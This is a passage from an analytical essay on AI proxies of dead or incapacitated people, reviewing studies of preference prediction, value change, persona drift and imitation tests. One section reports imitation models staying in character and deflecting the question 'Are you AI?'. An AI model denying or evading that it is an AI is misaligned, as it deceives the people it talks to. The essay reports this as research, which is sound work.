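### The Swiss prototype

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), published in *NEJM AI*, reported the first working test of a machine-learning predictor. Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the same long-running European survey of older people that Meier and colleagues drew on, to predict only whether a person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped.

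The researchers trained three models: one on demographic facts alone, one on data a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and a "personalized" one that also used richer information about the person's other preferences. They split the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with models trained on the other four. The models were up to 70.6% accurate on average, and all three were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

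In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3% of people wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time. Knowledge of the individual would then have given the best model only about seven more correct predictions per 100 patients. That gain would be worth having, but it is much smaller than "70.6%" suggests.

The comparison with partners also depends on how one counts "I have no idea" answers. Meier and colleagues' averages imply that on the questions about CPR and reduced awareness, partners were right roughly 54% of the time, wrong 29% of the time, and said "I have no idea" the rest of the time. Among those who gave an answer, about two thirds were right. Counting "no idea" as a mistake favors a model that always makes a prediction. In a hospital, though, a husband who admits he doesn't know is more helpful than one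 who guesses, because the doctors can then look for other evidence.

The models predicted which box a person ticked, and that answer may not match the person's considered wishes. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, who studied 1,469 older people in the Swiss survey, warn that people often know little about CPR survival rates, and that false beliefs about them may shape their answers. If a man would refuse CPR once a doctor had explained the odds, a model that predicts his uninformed "yes" still scores as correct.

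The prototype was trained on many people's survey answers, not on anyone's letters, so it also isn't a P4 in the original sense. Earp and colleagues call it "P4-like" and note the irony that two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a P4 could work any time soon. The prototype mostly supports Rid and Wendler's older idea, with more detail about each patient. It doesn't show that a language model can find a person's medical wishes in ten years of messages.

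### Language models on the same kind of task

Language models have predicted treatment choices with similar accuracy, but the evidence is weaker. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of choices correctly. In another experiment, accuracy after the model had seen five of a patient's earlier choices was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two treatments. It rose to 64% after ten choices and then stopped improving.

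*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, a related poster by the same group (Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir), reports on 50 synthetic patients based on real people's choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions comparing two treatments that differed in expected survival, chances of living a long time, limits on health, and cost. The group acknowledges in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that the figure of about 70% comes from data in which the patients' preferences were much alike, so it does not show whether the model could predict the preferences of people who differ from one another.

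*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a National University of Singapore project web page, reports a much higher figure of 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The project builds on Earp and colleagues' proposal. How impressive this result is depends on the questions, since predicting refusal for everyone would have scored 94.6% on the Swiss question about life-prolonging treatment.

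### Objections and replies

In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues respond to all the published criticisms of the P4 that they knew of. Several critics argue that language models are too unreliable for life-and-death decisions. Starke and Jox, for example, point out that the models sometimes take contradictory positions and change their moral judgments when someone rewords the question. Earp and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that the technology is improving quickly and that human surrogates are also inconsistent.

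Their positive evidence is less convincing. They cite a study in which a model given interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy, which they say approaches people's own consistency over two weeks. This appears to be Park and colleagues' normalized figure; the raw figure was about 66%. Accuracy on attitudes also may not carry over to medical choices, since a model can predict how someone votes but fail to predict whether they would accept a feeding tube.

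The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that a model's output often changes substantially with irrelevant features of the question, such as its politeness or choice of words. It is then unclear which output counts as the model's prediction about the patient. Earp and colleagues suggest asking the question in many different wordings and combining the results, and training the staff who ask it.

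Asking the proxy the same question in many ways would deal with accidents of wording, but not with a bias in the base model that affects every version. It also depends on a hospital having a protocol for this. A grieving son at home might ask, "You wouldn't have wanted us to keep you on that machine, would you, Dad?", and nobody would rephrase the question twenty times.

Critics also ask how anyone could show that a P4's prediction about a particular patient was right. Earp and colleagues concede that this will be hard, perhaps impossible, to do to everyone's satisfaction. There may be no record of what the patient thought. The patient can't confirm the prediction while incapacitated, and may die without regaining capacity. Patients who recover may give a different answer from the one they would have given before, because the illness has changed them. Earp and colleagues therefore admit that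 when no earlier statement settles the matter, there is no principled way to know for sure whether a decision matches what the patient would have wanted.

They add that relatives face the same difficulty, as does any other method. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject the P4 on these grounds and trust the family instead. They propose comparing the methods on people who can still answer, using imaginary scenarios. Where possible, researchers would also study patients close to losing capacity, making the prediction from earlier data only and then checking it against what the patient says shortly before losing capacity and, if the patient recovers, afterwards.

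A researcher named Ahmad uses data from Harborview, a hospital, to build models that predict whether patients would accept treatment, and he is preparing to test them on real patients there. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports that he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it, which skews the sample. If a model wrongly predicts that a woman would refuse treatment and her doctors act on it, she dies and no one discovers the mistake, whereas if it wrongly predicts that she would accept, she may survive and report the error. Ahmad hopes for models that are right about two thirds of the time, which is roughly how often relatives are right in hypothetical scenarios.

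Such tests can measure how often a method is right across many patients, but not whether it is right about S. If a predictor is correct for 70% of people like her, her family has a reason to take its answer seriously, but her husband and parents could still reasonably disagree about whether she is one of the other 30%. A clear message from S herself would be better evidence than the prediction or her family's judgment, but Marchegiani objects that her family could then read it without a P4. Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people write down their wishes while they can.

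### What doesn't carry over to the dead

The case for medical predictors depends heavily on somebody having to decide. Even doing nothing is a decision for S's doctors, because the tube feeding either continues or stops. A predictor that is often wrong is therefore still worth consulting if it is more accurate than what the hospital would otherwise use, such as a predictor that is right 70% of the time when a relative is right 68% of the time.

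A family can usually leave a question about a dead person unanswered. The brother who asks "Did you ever want to see me?" doesn't have to act on an answer, and "nobody knows" may be the most honest thing for him to hear. The mother who owns the house has to decide what to do with it, but she can do so for her own reasons. In such cases the proxy has to be reliable enough that hearing its answer is better than hearing none, so it isn't enough for it to guess slightly better than a relative would.

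Doctors also offer a short list of options and describe the patient's condition and prospects. Almost every percentage in this research comes from questions with two possible answers, so blind guessing is right half the time. A proxy of the father who quarreled with his son is asked questions like "What did you want for him?", and the answer could be the spare room, half the proceeds of the house, an apology, nothing, or something no one in the family has thought of. An accuracy of 70% on yes-or-no questions is very weak evidence of how often a model would answer such open-ended questions correctly.

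A proxy also can't rely on majority opinion the way predictors do. Predictors do well partly because people largely agree about permanent coma and hopeless treatment. There is no survey of what fathers would want for sons they wrongly believe to be thieves, and one probably wouldn't show 94.6% of them agreeing.

The choice between burial and cremation is much closer to the medical case. There are few options, the decision can't wait long, and researchers could survey similar people to learn what they choose. The children of the woman who swam in the sea could reasonably consult a model that had proved more accurate than relatives on this question, provided it gave them a probability and the evidence behind it.

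Surrogates and griefbots also differ in how long ago the person could last speak. A surrogate often speaks for someone who could still speak last month, and even then the patient's preferences may have changed since the family last heard them. A griefbot's users may keep asking it for advice for decades after the person's death.

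## How the match decays after the record ends

Ten years after her father's death, the daughter may still be asking his proxy for advice. By then two things could have gone wrong. Her father might have changed his mind if he had lived, while the proxy kept giving his old answers (value change). Or the proxy's answers might have shifted, so that they no longer match even the views he held when he died (model drift).

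### An invented example

Suppose the proxy gives the father's own answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions on the day he dies. Suppose also that on each question there is a 3% chance every year that he would have switched sides. After one year, the proxy matches him where it was right and he didn't switch (0.80 × 0.97 = 77.6%), and also where it was wrong and he came round to its answer (0.20 × 0.03 = 0.6%). That makes 78.2%. Repeating the step for n years gives:

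match after n years = 0.5 + (a − 0.5) × (1 − 2s)ⁿ

Here a is the accuracy at death and s is the yearly chance of a switch.

| Years since death | Match with the man who would have lived on | Match with the man who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 72% | 80% |
| 10 | 66% | 80% |
| 20 | 59% | 80% |
| 30 | 55% | 80% |

The middle column falls towards 50%, the level expected by chance. The last column stays at 80% because nothing about the dead man changes. So the decay matters only if his family wants to know what he would think today, rather than what he thought when he died.

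The formula assumes that every question has two answers, that he would be as likely to switch back as to switch, that his switches had nothing to do with whether the proxy was right, and that the proxy's answers never change. Its least realistic assumption is that he had the same 3% yearly chance of switching on every question. If he would never have switched on half of the questions and had a 6% yearly chance of switching on the rest, the average match after ten years would be 69%, with 80% on the settled questions and 58% on the others.

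### Repeated questions about dying

Nobody seems to have measured how much the match decays each year for the questions that families put to a proxy. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have asked the same people about end-of-life care more than once. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 such studies, of which 24 had usable figures. In 17 of the 24, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. The studies differed too much in their methods, intervals and definitions of stability to calculate an overall rate, but later papers sometimes give one. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite the review for the claim that only 70% of preferences are stable, but 70% was a threshold that most of the 24 studies exceeded.

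The review also found that seriously ill people changed their preferences less than older adults without a serious illness, and people who had planned their care changed theirs less than people who hadn't. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. If this carries over to proxies, an old message refusing something is better evidence than an equally old message asking for it.

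Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) dispute the reassuring reading in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, and in 10 of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Some of this instability comes from counting patients as unstable after a single change, even if they later changed back, and from using the highest figure when a study reported several.

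Among the 15 better studies, each additional time researchers asked patients added about 7 percentage points to the share who changed their answers, while the length of the study made no detectable difference. Steady drift away from old views should produce more change in longer studies. More change with repeated asking looks like fluctuation, since a patient who answers six times has more chances to be caught in a different mood. However, the estimate for study length was too imprecise to rule out an extra 8 points a year, so a steady 3% drift could easily be there too.

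Mood and circumstances seemed to affect what patients wanted. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift their goals from living longer to living better. In another, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. They also mention a study in which terminally ill patients rated their will to live every 12 hours, and the ratings changed with their health and emotions.

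If the father's views fluctuated like this, the curve above has the wrong shape. A proxy built from his last messages would lose some accuracy within weeks, as his mood passed, and then level off. Using messages from several years would fix this, because the final month may be the least typical in the record.

General aims may fluctuate less than the wish to stay alive. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked how important six things were to frail older people over 24 weeks. The importance of extending life was stable for only 61% of participants. For the other five, which included being comfortable, staying independent and supporting the people close to them, the figure was at least 80%. The father's concern for his wife's comfort is more like these five, so it is probably one of the safer things to carry forward.

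Some apparent changes of mind are only errors in answering. King (2024), in *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, notes that for over 75 years survey researchers have seen large shares of people change their answers, even when nothing material has happened in between. Suppose a man has a settled view but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time because he is tired or misreads the question. Two of his answers will then disagree 18% of the time. The participants in Park and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their survey answers in two weeks, and treating that as a rate of value change would overstate how quickly people's values change.

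### Values over decades

A proxy may stay in use for much longer than these medical studies lasted. Research on personal values, such as security, tradition or achievement, covers longer periods, but there isn't much of it. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most studies that followed the same adults lasted between three months and three years, and the exceptions ran for 12, 18 and 26 years. The paper itself adds 11 years of data.

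The two longest studies come from Germany. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and checked the results against a representative sample of the population. They found that values continue to develop in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. The second sample matters because peace activists may hold their values more firmly than most people.

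One person's values can change a lot even if values change slowly on average. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, which reports the 12-year study, lists three possible causes of change that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified: events that affect a whole society, such as a war or a pandemic; physical decline; and life events such as marriage, parenthood or retirement. The father's record ends before he could retire or become frail. Predicting how his values would have changed would require knowing which of these things would have happened to him and how he would have responded.

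Older people in European surveys put more weight on tradition and security, and less on achievement and power, than younger people do. These differences may not reliably show how to age the proxy, because a survey that compares generations at one moment can't separate the effect of age from the effect of growing up in a different time.

### People underestimate their own change

Someone who prepares a proxy before dying could record how they expect to feel later, and relatives could rely on remarks like "I'll never want to live anywhere else." Both approaches work only if people can predict how they will change.

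In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson concluded that people generally underestimate how much they will change. They asked more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 40-year-olds with the memories of 50-year-olds, since both describe the same decade of life. For values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values. Another 7,130 named their favorite music, food, hobby and type of vacation, and their best friend. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. The gap in values and preferences shrank with age but was still there after 50.

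In *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, the psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2013) objected that the study used memories instead of data on actual change. If 50-year-olds exaggerate how different they used to be, the 40-year-olds' predictions might be fine. He said the effect would be easier to believe with real measurements of change. The original paper contains a partial answer. In a separate sample of 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. Quoidbach and colleagues' participants remembered almost the same stability (0.51) but predicted more (0.65), so the memories look about right. But this check covered only personality, and it compared different people who had taken different tests.

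Another objection, more interesting for proxies, comes from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, as reported by the science journalist Berreby. Suppose each of your five favorites has a 30% chance of changing in ten years. The best prediction for each one is "the same", so you will predict no changes, even if you know that one or two will probably happen. Quoidbach and colleagues had already tested something close to this by asking 1,163 people how much they would "change as a person". The gap remained, which answers the objection for personality but not for the favorites.

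Ellenberg's point also applies to the father's proxy. For any single question, the best guess is that he would still think what he thought when he died, as long as a change of mind was less likely than not. The proxy can therefore give the best available answer to every question and still be wrong about many of them.

Later studies followed the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three rounds of an American survey, about nine years apart, in which 2,390 people rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. Of these people, 37.7% predicted the right amount of change, 26.4% too much and 35.9% too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change. That is true of 64.1% of them, but 73.6% were either accurate or expected too little.

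Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalyzed the same survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and reached the opposite conclusion. Harris and Busseri had relied mainly on averages, which can stay the same even when every individual's rating changes. When Quoidbach and his colleagues looked at individuals, they found that people did underestimate how much their ratings would change, though only by about 0.15 points.

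I think a better test is whether the effect survives more reliable measurement.

Random error in two ratings made ten years apart makes a person's actual change look larger than it is. A rating and a prediction made in the same sitting share the same mood and the same reading of the question, which makes predicted change look smaller. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) contains a hint that these effects matter. The study followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, and compared predicted, actual and remembered change in values, personality and, for the second group, performance on factual questions. On average, participants clearly underestimated their future change on every measure except a ten-item personality test, which was the more reliable of the two personality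 tests.

So people probably underestimate how much they will change, but by less than the original study suggested. Molouki and colleagues also found that people mostly overlooked change for the worse. Students whose personality ratings fell by 12 points on a 100-point scale over the year had expected them to rise by 4. A man who records messages for his future grandchildren may likewise describe a wiser, kinder version of himself, and a proxy trained on those messages would reproduce that optimism. However, the students were in their early twenties, and most people who prepare a proxy are older.

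Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated personality as changing less than almost anything else. Data on 166,971 people from eight long-running surveys showed that average personality changes about as much as life satisfaction, health or income, and often more. Relatives may make the same mistake about the dead, so a daughter's belief that "Dad would never have changed" is a weak reason to trust an answer he gave ten years earlier.

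### Drift within a conversation

The proxy can change too, even within one conversation. A builder usually puts the description of the father at the start of the prompt. As the daughter's messages and the model's replies accumulate, that description becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. If an early reply includes a guess that he would sell the house, later replies will tend to build on that guess as though he had said it.

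*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how long chatbots keep to an assigned role. The researchers gave two chatbots instructions about how to behave, let them talk to each other, and tested whether they still followed the instructions. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. The paper traces this partly to attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text affects the next word. The opening instructions received less attention as the conversation went on. Both models are now old, and newer ones may hold a role for longer.

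Researchers have since tried to fix this problem through training. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues scored whether a model's lines agreed with its assigned description and with each other, and rewarded it for consistency. This reduced inconsistency by more than half. But a consistent proxy can still be inaccurate. If the description wrongly presents the father as unforgiving, the proxy will portray him that way throughout the conversation.

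*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, describes a different kind of drift, away from the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. Models drifted more often when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. A mourner who asks "Is it really you?" meets both conditions. The researchers reduced the drift by keeping the model's internal activity within a normal range for the assistant. It is unclear how well this would work for a griefbot, because the builder wants the model to sound like the father, not an assistant.

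Starting a new conversation removes this kind of drift, unless the proxy saves old conversations as memories. If it does, it can repeat the daughter's own remarks months later in her father's voice.

### A new base model

Over ten years, the company that runs the proxy will probably replace the base model several times. A written description and a searchable archive can move to the new model, but fine-tuned weights generally can't, so the builder has to fine-tune the new model. Morris and Brubaker warn that an old ghost may stop running on newer infrastructure, and that its users may then grieve a second time.

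Replacing the model with a newer version can improve the proxy on average and still change many of its answers. Suppose the old version was right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the new one is right on 83%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 30% of the questions. The real figure is probably lower, because both versions work from the same record and are likely to make related mistakes, but it can't be less than 3%. The daughter might ask about the house again and get the opposite answer, without knowing that a software update caused the change.

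### Corrections from the family

Relatives also change the proxy by correcting it. This works well for details, such as a nickname the dead person never used or a story with the wrong ending. Correcting the proxy's account of the person's wishes may do more harm than good, because it pulls the proxy towards the relative's idea of the person, as with the widow who checked her husband's answers.

If the daughter is as accurate as the average surrogate and corrects every answer she disagrees with, the proxy's accuracy about the man as he was when he died falls from 80% to 68%. If he had lived another ten years and his values had changed as in the first example, the corrected proxy would match his answers about 60% of the time, compared with 66% without her corrections.

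A daughter's corrections to her father's proxy may also reflect changes in her own feelings. If she reconciles with her brother at fifty, her corrections may make the proxy sound reconciled with him too.

A builder can limit the damage from relatives' corrections by accepting only those supported by evidence, such as a letter or a remembered conversation, and by storing them separately from the dead person's own words. The original version then remains available for comparison.

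### Frozen or updated

A frozen proxy keeps the same record, model and settings. This is easiest with an open-weight model, because the family can keep a copy. The proxy's answers grow out of date, but everyone knows when the record ends. An answer labeled "based on what he wrote up to 2026" is still a claim about a real man, and a newly found letter could show that it is wrong.

An updated proxy is meant to match the man as he would be if he had lived. The case for updating is strongest when something important has happened since his death. Suppose that 70% of men like him would change their minds about a son after watching the son care for his mother for five years. If the proxy had an 80% chance of being right when he died, its original answer has only a 38% chance of matching what he would think now, while the opposite answer has a 62% chance, so refusing to update would be a mistake.

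But the 70% can only be estimated from other people. Without good evidence about the direction of change, updating makes the proxy worse. In the first example, suppose the proxy also switched 3% of its answers each year at random, the same rate at which he would have changed his. After ten years it would match the answers he would have given by then 59% of the time, compared with 66% for the frozen version. Its match with the answers he held when he died would also have fallen, from 80% to 66%. Nobody could detect the poorer match with his later views, because he didn't live to express them.

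Much of what families want from an updated proxy doesn't require its values to change. The daughter can tell a frozen proxy that her mother is ill, or that the supposedly stolen money was a loan, and ask again. The proxy then applies his old values to the new facts. Adding newly found letters is also safe in principle, since they are evidence about the man. For questions about his wishes, a frozen proxy that accepts new facts and documents seems better than one whose values change on their own.

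The choice between a static and an evolving proxy is hardest when the dead person is a child. Morris and Brubaker imagine parents who create a ghost of a dead son or daughter. A static version would talk like a small child forever, while an evolving one could age along with the child's former classmates. If a girl died at seven, her proxy at twenty might express opinions about university, politics and her parents' divorce. Her record would contain almost nothing about these subjects, so nearly all of the opinions would come from the base model and from what her parents had hoped for her.

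## Whether friends and family can tell the model from the person

If friends and relatives can reliably tell an imitation of someone from the real person, a proxy that convinces them has passed a demanding test. Researchers have tested whether they can in four experiments, all with imitations of living people, who could supply real replies for comparison.

### Three minutes with a friend

Shi and colleagues recruited 114 people who each knew at least one of 12 imitated individuals. A judge chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Before the next chat, the researchers told the judge whether the partner had been the person or a model. They slowed the models to match the imitated person's typing speed. Some chats started from a light topic, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and others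 from a personal one, such as a favorite trip with friends.

| Who was typing | Judged to be the person | Average rating, light topics | Average rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
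| Llama, fine-tuned on about 13,000 examples, no memories | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| The same, with memories | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

The best model passed in 44% of its chats and the real people in only 71% of theirs, so judges mistook someone they knew for a machine about three times in ten. If half the chats had been with the best model and half with the person, the judges would have been right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. On light topics such as hot dogs, where a three-minute chat gives even a good friend little to judge by, the real people's average rating was barely above the midpoint of the scale.

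Adding memories to the best model raised its ratings on personal topics but hardly changed how often it passed. The difference between 42.1% and 44.4% is well within the margin of error. So a model that knew very little about the person's life could pass almost as often as one that had a summary of it.

Only how often judges texted with the person and how much experience they had with AI predicted whether they would catch a model. Friends and siblings who rarely texted with the person struggled, however close they were. A widow who lived with her husband for forty years may have exchanged few messages with him beyond shopping lists, so she knows his opinions far better than the way he typed. A colleague who texted him daily might catch the proxy sooner than she does.

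The judges who did best asked about current events or about where the other person was at that moment. When the topic was a football watch party, for instance, a question about the recent Super Bowl halftime show exposed the model. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character and deflected the question. But asking about current events or his whereabouts doesn't help a mourner who is talking to a proxy of her father. She already knows that he is dead and hasn't seen last night's game, so she can't use a vague answer to such questions to judge the rest of what the proxy produces.

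Judges also let factual oddities pass. In one chat, a fine-tuned model without memories claimed to have bought an expensive camera and taken pictures of friends. The judge didn't remember this friend being into photography and said so, but still gave a rating of 6 out of 7 because the conversational style matched. In another, the model wrote that it had skipped an insane number of classes, and then that it hadn't skipped any. That judge gave it a 7, citing its attitude to humanities classes. Since a friend may well have done things we never heard about, a judge can reasonably accept events that the model invented.

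Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties. Shi and colleagues suggest that other people might be easier to fool, although they didn't test this. For some of the imitated people, they had only 20 chats, from two judges.

### Friends and strangers

Guo and colleagues tested whether knowing the person helps judges tell that person's replies from a model's. The judges were seven acquaintances who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five strangers who received only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics. For each prompt, a judge saw the volunteer's real reply shuffled among replies from the five builds, and ranked all six by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Thirty prompts were everyday questions, such as "What news did you see recently?", and thirty were about opinions and preferences.

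The acquaintances ranked the real reply first more often than any model's. The strangers instead preferred the replies of the build that had a memory system but no fine-tuning, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. This build's reply favored big cities but also expressed an occasional wish for a quiet town. A balanced answer like this sounds sensible to someone who has only read a profile of the volunteer, but a friend might know that the volunteer never talks that way.

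Over generations, a griefbot's users become more like the strangers, because they know less about the person it imitates. The daughter remembers how her father wrote, but her children may remember only a few visits, and her grandchildren will know little more than his name and date of birth. If the result holds more widely, her grandchildren might find the proxy more convincing than his real letters.

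Guo and colleagues excluded immediate relatives, so their results don't directly apply to a widow or daughter. Twelve people made all the judgments, which concerned one volunteer. The statistical tests mainly show that these judges had consistent preferences about this person, and another volunteer might be easier or harder to imitate.

The acquaintances ranked the fine-tuned model above the retrieval model in 61% of comparisons, even though half the prompts were about opinions, where retrieval helped more than fine-tuning did. A model that combined the two beat retrieval alone 69% of the time. People seem to give a lot of weight to how something sounds when judging who wrote it, so a builder who relied on their rankings would choose a proxy that sounds more like the person over one that reproduces the person's opinions more accurately.

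One prompt was about the kinds of films or TV shows the volunteer liked. The fine-tuned build answered mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval build answered action and fantasy such as *The Lord of the Rings*, and a combined build answered mostly science fiction, such as *Interstellar*. Guo and colleagues use these replies to illustrate differences in style and detail, but the replies also describe different tastes. Someone could find the first reply the most natural of the three even if it misstated what the volunteer liked.

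They also varied how much of the archive the best build could use, from the latest year to all ten. Its replies became more similar to the volunteer's as they added older messages, up to about eight years, then levelled off and got slightly worse. Very old messages may no longer reflect the person, which fits the evidence on value change. However, the researchers measured similarity with automatic scores that count shared words and phrases, not with human judges. In the main test, only about 16% of the words or word fragments in this build's replies also appeared in the volunteer's. Scores of this kind would rate "sell it" as closer to "don't sell it" than to "I'd get rid of the place". The eight-year result is therefore evidence about wording, and the best cutoff for predicting someone's wishes could be much shorter or longer.

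### Competing with a human impostor

A model that fools a person's friends half the time is less alarming if another friend could fool them just as easily. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using the three-player format of Alan Turing's 1950 Imitation Game, in which a judge questions two hidden players and decides which is which. In the paper's Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats with two players in the same room and has ten minutes to pick out the target, a specific person the judge knows. The target behaves naturally, while the other player, an impersonator who also knows the target, tries to pass as them.

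The players discuss an invented emergency, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic, because a question like "What did you give me for my birthday?" would immediately reveal the impersonator. In the all-human version, the judge and the target each earned $5 if the judge guessed correctly, and the impersonator earned $10 if the judge guessed wrong.

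Ten groups of three friends first played without any AI, taking turns in each role. Every participant had said they knew the others well. The judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%. With so few rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%, so Wellyanto and colleagues don't claim that people did better than a coin flip.

The judges felt much surer than this. On a slider, they rated their chance of having chosen correctly at 80% on average. The average was 85.9% when they were right and 71.9% when they were wrong, so their confidence was some guide to their accuracy but remained high even when they were wrong. The Swiss respondents who claimed to know their partners' last wishes were similarly overconfident.

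Closeness had no clear effect. Of the three closest groups, two identified the target every time and the third never did. Close friends are better both at spotting an impostor and at impersonating the target, and these effects may cancel out. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether it mattered if the impersonator was closer to the target than the judge was, and found a weak trend in the expected direction that could easily be chance.

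A similar problem could arise with a proxy. If a daughter supplies the messages her father sent her, the model learns how he wrote to her, which is also what she will use to judge it. An early version of the researchers' own system that could search only the target's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly with family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only his messages on the dating app Tinder was aggressively flirty. Each version might have convinced the people he had written those messages to.

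### Seven of ten and thirteen of twenty

In the AI rounds, the model imitated the paper's lead author. His system used Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. It searched 434,085 messages from six platforms, written between 2013 and 2024, and also used his personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. He wrote the last two for the system, so a proxy for a dead person could include such documents only if the person had written them before dying. They seemed to help. For example, the model treated "ok2", an Indonesian slang expression he uses, as a typing error until the description explained it.

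Twenty of the author's friends took part in pairs. They had known him for two to thirteen years, and nobody told them that an AI was playing. In the first round, the system and one friend each impersonated the author while the other friend judged. The judges chose the system over the friend in 7 of 10 games. In the last round, each friend judged a game between the real author and the system, and they chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

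Wellyanto and colleagues warn that neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance, so the results do not establish that the model is more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time, and at least thirteen in twenty about 13% of the time. If judges pick the author 65% of the time, it would take roughly 90 games to have a good chance of detecting that preference. Thirteen of twenty also does not show that the model was as convincing as the author, because it does not rule out a real preference for him.

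The order of the rounds also complicates the results, because by the last round every judge had already read the system's messages in the first, and half had spent a round impersonating the author. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him sound less like himself. In a middle round, included mainly to keep up the deception, he had to tell his own friends apart and was right in 5 of 10 games.

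When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had been suspicious. Several thought the style was overdone: too many emojis, "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation when the author tends to save it for the end. The system reproduced his habits but used them too often or at the wrong moment. A griefbot could similarly repeat a father's occasional joke about the gutters in every reply.

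Other friends noticed behavior that was out of character. One said the author would have been more proactive. Another called the system incompetent and got no reaction, but said the real author "would've pushed back". The prompt included an instruction to stay on topic, so the lack of pushback may have come from that instruction and not from a failure to capture his personality.

Facts about his life came up less often. The system rarely invented any, but it rarely used the ones it had. One judge identified the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The system had been given the same exchange but didn't respond to it.

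### Ten questions for a philosopher

The earliest of the four experiments used more serious questions than the argument about a baby elephant, which reveals little about anyone's convictions. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his writing on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Participants then tried to find Dennett's answer among the five.

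Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to succeed about 80% of the time. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, at 48%, and ordinary participants were close to chance at telling the human answer from the machine's. On the questions about robots and free will, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's own.

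The experts' 51% is better than it sounds, because they had to reject four imitations at once. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to pick the real answer as any one imitation. That expert would find the real answer among five half the time, or 4/(4 + 4), but would choose it over a single imitation 80% of the time, or 4/(4 + 1). By this rough conversion, the experts were considerably better at recognizing Dennett's philosophy than the friends in the Personal Imitation Game were at recognizing each other.

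The experts had also studied the books in which Dennett set out and defended his views over several decades. Relatives who want to know what a man thought about his son have no such books. Despite this advantage, the experts attributed a machine's answer to Dennett about half the time. Some of the model's answers contradicted his views, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn against treating its output as Dennett's opinions.

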